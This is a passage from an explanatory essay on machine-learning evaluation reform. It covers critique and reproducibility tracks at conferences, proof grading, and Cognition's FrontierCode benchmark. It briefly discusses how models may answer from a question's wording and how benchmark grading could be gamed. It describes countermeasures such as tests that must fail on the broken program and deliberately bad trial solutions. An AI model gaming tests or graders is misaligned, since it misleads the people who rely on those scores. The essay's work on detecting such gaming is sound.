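If authors won't test their own models, other people might. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that the large conferences create a track for "refutations and critiques". They argue that a few weeks is too little time for reviewers to find deep flaws, and that conferences have no good way to correct a paper after accepting it. Critics would have more time than reviewers, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticised.

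Their case rests partly on anecdotes, as they admit, but some are telling. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned rival and reported this only on Twitter, explaining that the field wouldn't value a paper about it. Another wrote a peer-reviewed critique of a well-known paper for the online journal *Distill*, and it received about 2% as many citations as the original. A third chose TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies, but still had to argue hard against indifferent reviewers. But such work can succeed in existing venues. A 2021 critique of progress in reinforcement learning won an award in a conference's main track.

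Under the proposal, reviewers would accept only critiques that are rigorous, constructive and aimed at the central claims of influential work. These criteria should discourage nit-picking and personal attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues also want the criticised authors to take part in the review, because critics make mistakes too. For example, one team claimed that a defence against attacks on image classifiers was ineffective, but later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims.

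Some venues have already moved in this direction. In 2020, workshops called ML Retrospectives invited authors to correct their own earlier papers. A 2023 language technology conference had a "reality check" track, which, according to Reiter, asked for papers on whether reported gains were meaningful. In 2026 NeurIPS renamed its datasets and benchmarks track "Evaluations & Datasets". In a blog post about the change, the organisers explicitly invite negative results and critical analyses, and say they made the change because disagreements between researchers often come from differences in how they evaluate models (NeurIPS, 2026).

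The reproducibility challenge has also gained status. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces that the challenge is now an official track of the conference, after eight years as a separate event. Its organisers say that reproducibility studies are hard to reward in a field that values novelty, and that they have gradually increased the incentives. The credit is still smaller than for an ordinary NeurIPS paper. Authors must first get the study into TMLR, and papers in this track do not appear in the conference proceedings (NeurIPS, 2026).

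Reproducing a result is different from checking its validity. A model that answers from the wording of the questions will do so again when someone else runs the code. The new track also accepts studies that extend a finding to new data or settings, which are more likely to expose a shortcut. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar distinction, and they chose the name "refutations and critiques" partly to cover results that are reproducible but misleading.

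Outside criticism is probably a weak deterrent. In 2019, participants in the challenge signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those NeurIPS had accepted. Criticism also comes after the author has benefited from acceptance. For the check to be worthwhile, the author in the example would need to expect either a serious loss of reputation or a fairly high chance of exposure.

### Why mathematics and coding changed first

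Many mathematics tests for language models used to score only the final answer, so a model could get full marks for a lucky guess or for two errors that cancelled out. Graded proofs became a prominent alternative in 2025, when the coordinators of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked full written solutions from a Google DeepMind model by the standards they apply to school students. Marking takes expert time, and an expert can miss a gap in a proof. By 2026, developers were also publishing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but they don't have to trust the model's account of its reasoning.

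Coding tests have also moved beyond the final result. Most ran a model's program and checked its output. In June 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark that also grades the quality of the code. It assesses whether the people who maintain a software project would accept, or "merge", the model's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

For example, in one task from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly. The output was correct, but if someone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a "blocker", a fault serious enough to prevent a merge, so the solution scored zero.

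FrontierCode also includes a check similar to the counterfactual pair. When a model writes tests for its own repair, the graders run those tests on the original, broken program, where they must fail. A test that passes on both versions is uninformative, like a model that gives the same answer to two different pictures. Checks like this count toward the score, so a developer who wants a high rank can't skip them.

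The grading could be gamed, because a language model judges some aspects of style. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy programmer might. The author also writes a valid but unusual solution to check that the grading accepts it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding test. The company made this comparison itself and keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of an updated version, confirms that the grading combines hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria.

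Setting this up takes a lot of work. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in the first version, or over 6,000 hours in total. After that, a computer can grade each new solution with little human help. Companies also have a commercial reason to fund the work, because customers want code they can use.

Checking is easier in theorem proving and programming mainly because the model's output contains what has to be checked. A proof contains the steps meant to establish the theorem. A program contains the instructions that produce its result, and a grader can run it as often as necessary. When a model answers a question about a picture, neither the answer nor a written explanation shows whether the model used the picture, so the experimenter has to run the model again with a different picture.

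Changing a photograph properly also takes more work than changing a program. The original, broken version of a program already exists, so FrontierCode's graders can use it as their second case, but somebody has to find or make the second case for a photograph. This takes much less work when a program draws the pictures, as it did for the coordinate plots that Ye and colleagues used, but plots can't replace photographs or medical scans in every test.
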